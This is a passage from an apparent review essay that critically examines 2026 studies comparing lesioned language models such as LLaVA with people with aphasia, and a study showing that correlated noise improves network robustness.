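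McNeal and Ratan Murty also tested whether a change designed for one model works on another. The changes transferred poorly between standard networks, so these networks make similar predictions in different ways and can't all respond to small changes as the brain does. Changes made with the more robust networks transferred better and altered images in recognisable ways. However, those networks share an architecture and a training method, which could explain their agreement even if they don't respond as the brain does. Scanning people's brains while they view the altered images, and images with random noise of equal size, would test whether they do.

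### Language models with aphasia

Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams damaged LLaVA 1.6, a language model that can describe images, by putting random noise in the weights of one layer at a time. Both compared the model's naming errors on a standard test of 175 pictures with those of people with aphasia. Noise is the intervention in these studies, and the controls concern the comparison with patients.

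*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* counted seven kinds of response, such as correct names, words with a related meaning and made-up words. For 97.8% of 278 patients, some version of the damaged model matched at least six of the seven counts within the variation expected when a patient repeats the test. But the search covered 4,000 settings with 50 seeds each, or 200,000 versions per patient. With only five settings drawn at random, there was a match for 34.9% of patients.

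Its baseline drew each of the seven counts independently, which destroys the relations between them. 25.8% of patients matched one of five such draws, a chance of about 5.8% per draw. If all patients were equally easy to match, 50 draws would match 95% of them. Patients differ, so the true figure would be lower, but a high match rate after 200,000 attempts is weak evidence on its own.

The fairer comparison is 34.9% against 25.8%, but even this gap may have a simple cause. Each patient's seven counts must add up to 175, and so must the model's. Independently drawn counts usually don't, so they are less likely to match a patient's. A baseline that kept the total at 175 would show whether the damaged model captures anything else about how the errors occur together.

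In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by asking whether LLaVA and 88 patients make a given kind of error on the same pictures. They also drew on a theory that a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA produces pieces of text and has no stage that assembles sounds, so they predicted that its errors would resemble those of patients only when the errors arise in choosing the word.

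| Response | Example for "cat" | Prediction | Rank correlation across pictures (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | cat | Match | 0.50 (0.37 to 0.61) |
| Unrelated word | table | Match | 0.44 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| No response | | Open | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.54) |
| Related in meaning and sound | rat | Match | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.52) |
| Made-up word that sounds similar | cag | Open | 0.35 (0.21 to 0.47) |
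| Related in meaning | dog | Match | 0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) |
| Real word that sounds similar | mat | No match | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26) |
| Made-up word with no resemblance | flom | No match | 0.08 (−0.06 to 0.23) |

Of the eight kinds of error, the two predicted not to match were the two that didn't. A random choice of two would be this pair one time in 28. But the prediction was not entirely blind, because the earlier study had already found that the model rarely produces real words that merely sound similar. Given that one, a random choice of the other would be right one time in seven. Some of the intervals also overlap, so the kinds that match and the kinds that don't are less clearly separated than a list of significant and non-significant results suggests.

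Yang and colleagues call the separation clear at every layer, but their own figures show it is less clear at layer 19, where damage gave a correlation of 0.27 for real words that sound similar. With 175 pictures, that correlation has a p-value of about 0.0003, or roughly 0.01 after correcting for the choice among 40 layers. They also contradict themselves on model size. In the results section, they write that their experiments can't settle whether the pattern depends on scale, but in the discussion they write that the experiments establish the need for 13 billion parameters.

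As a control, Yang and colleagues randomly reassigned the pictures 10,000 times, and chance did not appear to explain any of the six matches. This rules out accidental agreement but not a shared cause. A stethoscope is harder for almost any system to name than a ball, because the word is longer and rarer, and reassigning the pictures removes those differences too. A closer control would damage the model somewhere else, for example by blurring the pictures until accuracy fell by the same amount. If blurring produced the same correlations, they would reflect the difficulty of the pictures rather than how patients or models choose words. Correcting for word length and frequency would also help.

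The responses suggest that the patients' and the model's errors have different causes. Excluding pictures that drew no response, the most frequent type of error on a picture was never the same for the patients and the model. LLaVA almost never named slippers correctly, which Yang and colleagues attribute to how the picture looks rather than to language.

### Different causes and useful models

Two systems can fail on the same items because the items are hard, even if the systems process them in unrelated ways. Their totals can also match because the measure allows few possible results, as with three groups of contacts or seven counts with a fixed sum. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* states that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms. It also reports that Roll and colleagues (2026) damaged five text-only models and found symptoms largely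 distinct from those of human aphasia.

A model can be worth studying even if its mechanism differs from the brain's. Researchers can damage one layer of a model, restore it and damage another, using the same pictures each time. A stroke damages whatever the affected artery supplied, and it can't be repeated in the same patient. Older models of naming had separate stages for meaning and sound because their designers put them there, so their success was poor evidence that people have those stages. LLaVA was not built to imitate patients, so a match with them is more informative, provided that simple explanations such as word length don't account for it.

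Researchers can also use models to show that an idea from biology would work. Neurons' responses vary from one presentation of an image to the next, and these variations are correlated across neurons. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether such correlations could be useful. They added noise to one layer of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, then retrained the later layers. Under a strong attack, the network was 55% accurate when the noise followed the correlations that attacks cause in that layer, 24% accurate with independent noise of the same total variance, and 0% accurate without noise. Under motion blur, it was 64% accurate with noise shaped by the effects of blur, and about 30% accurate with either independent noise or no noise.

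These results show that correlated noise can protect a network better than independent noise of equal variance, but not that the brain uses its noise this way. The correlations for blur and similar changes rarely protected against other changes, so a brain would need to learn many such correlations or find a more general pattern. Correlations taken from the network's response to plain random noise protected against attacks almost as well as those taken from attacks, and slightly better when the attacks were strong. Preble and colleagues argue that a brain could learn such correlations from local activity alone, something physiologists could look for.

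In their work on aphasia, Yang and colleagues predict that a model with an added component for speech sounds would, when damaged, confuse "cat" with "mat" on the same pictures as patients do. If a model trained only on text did the same, that would count against their explanation.
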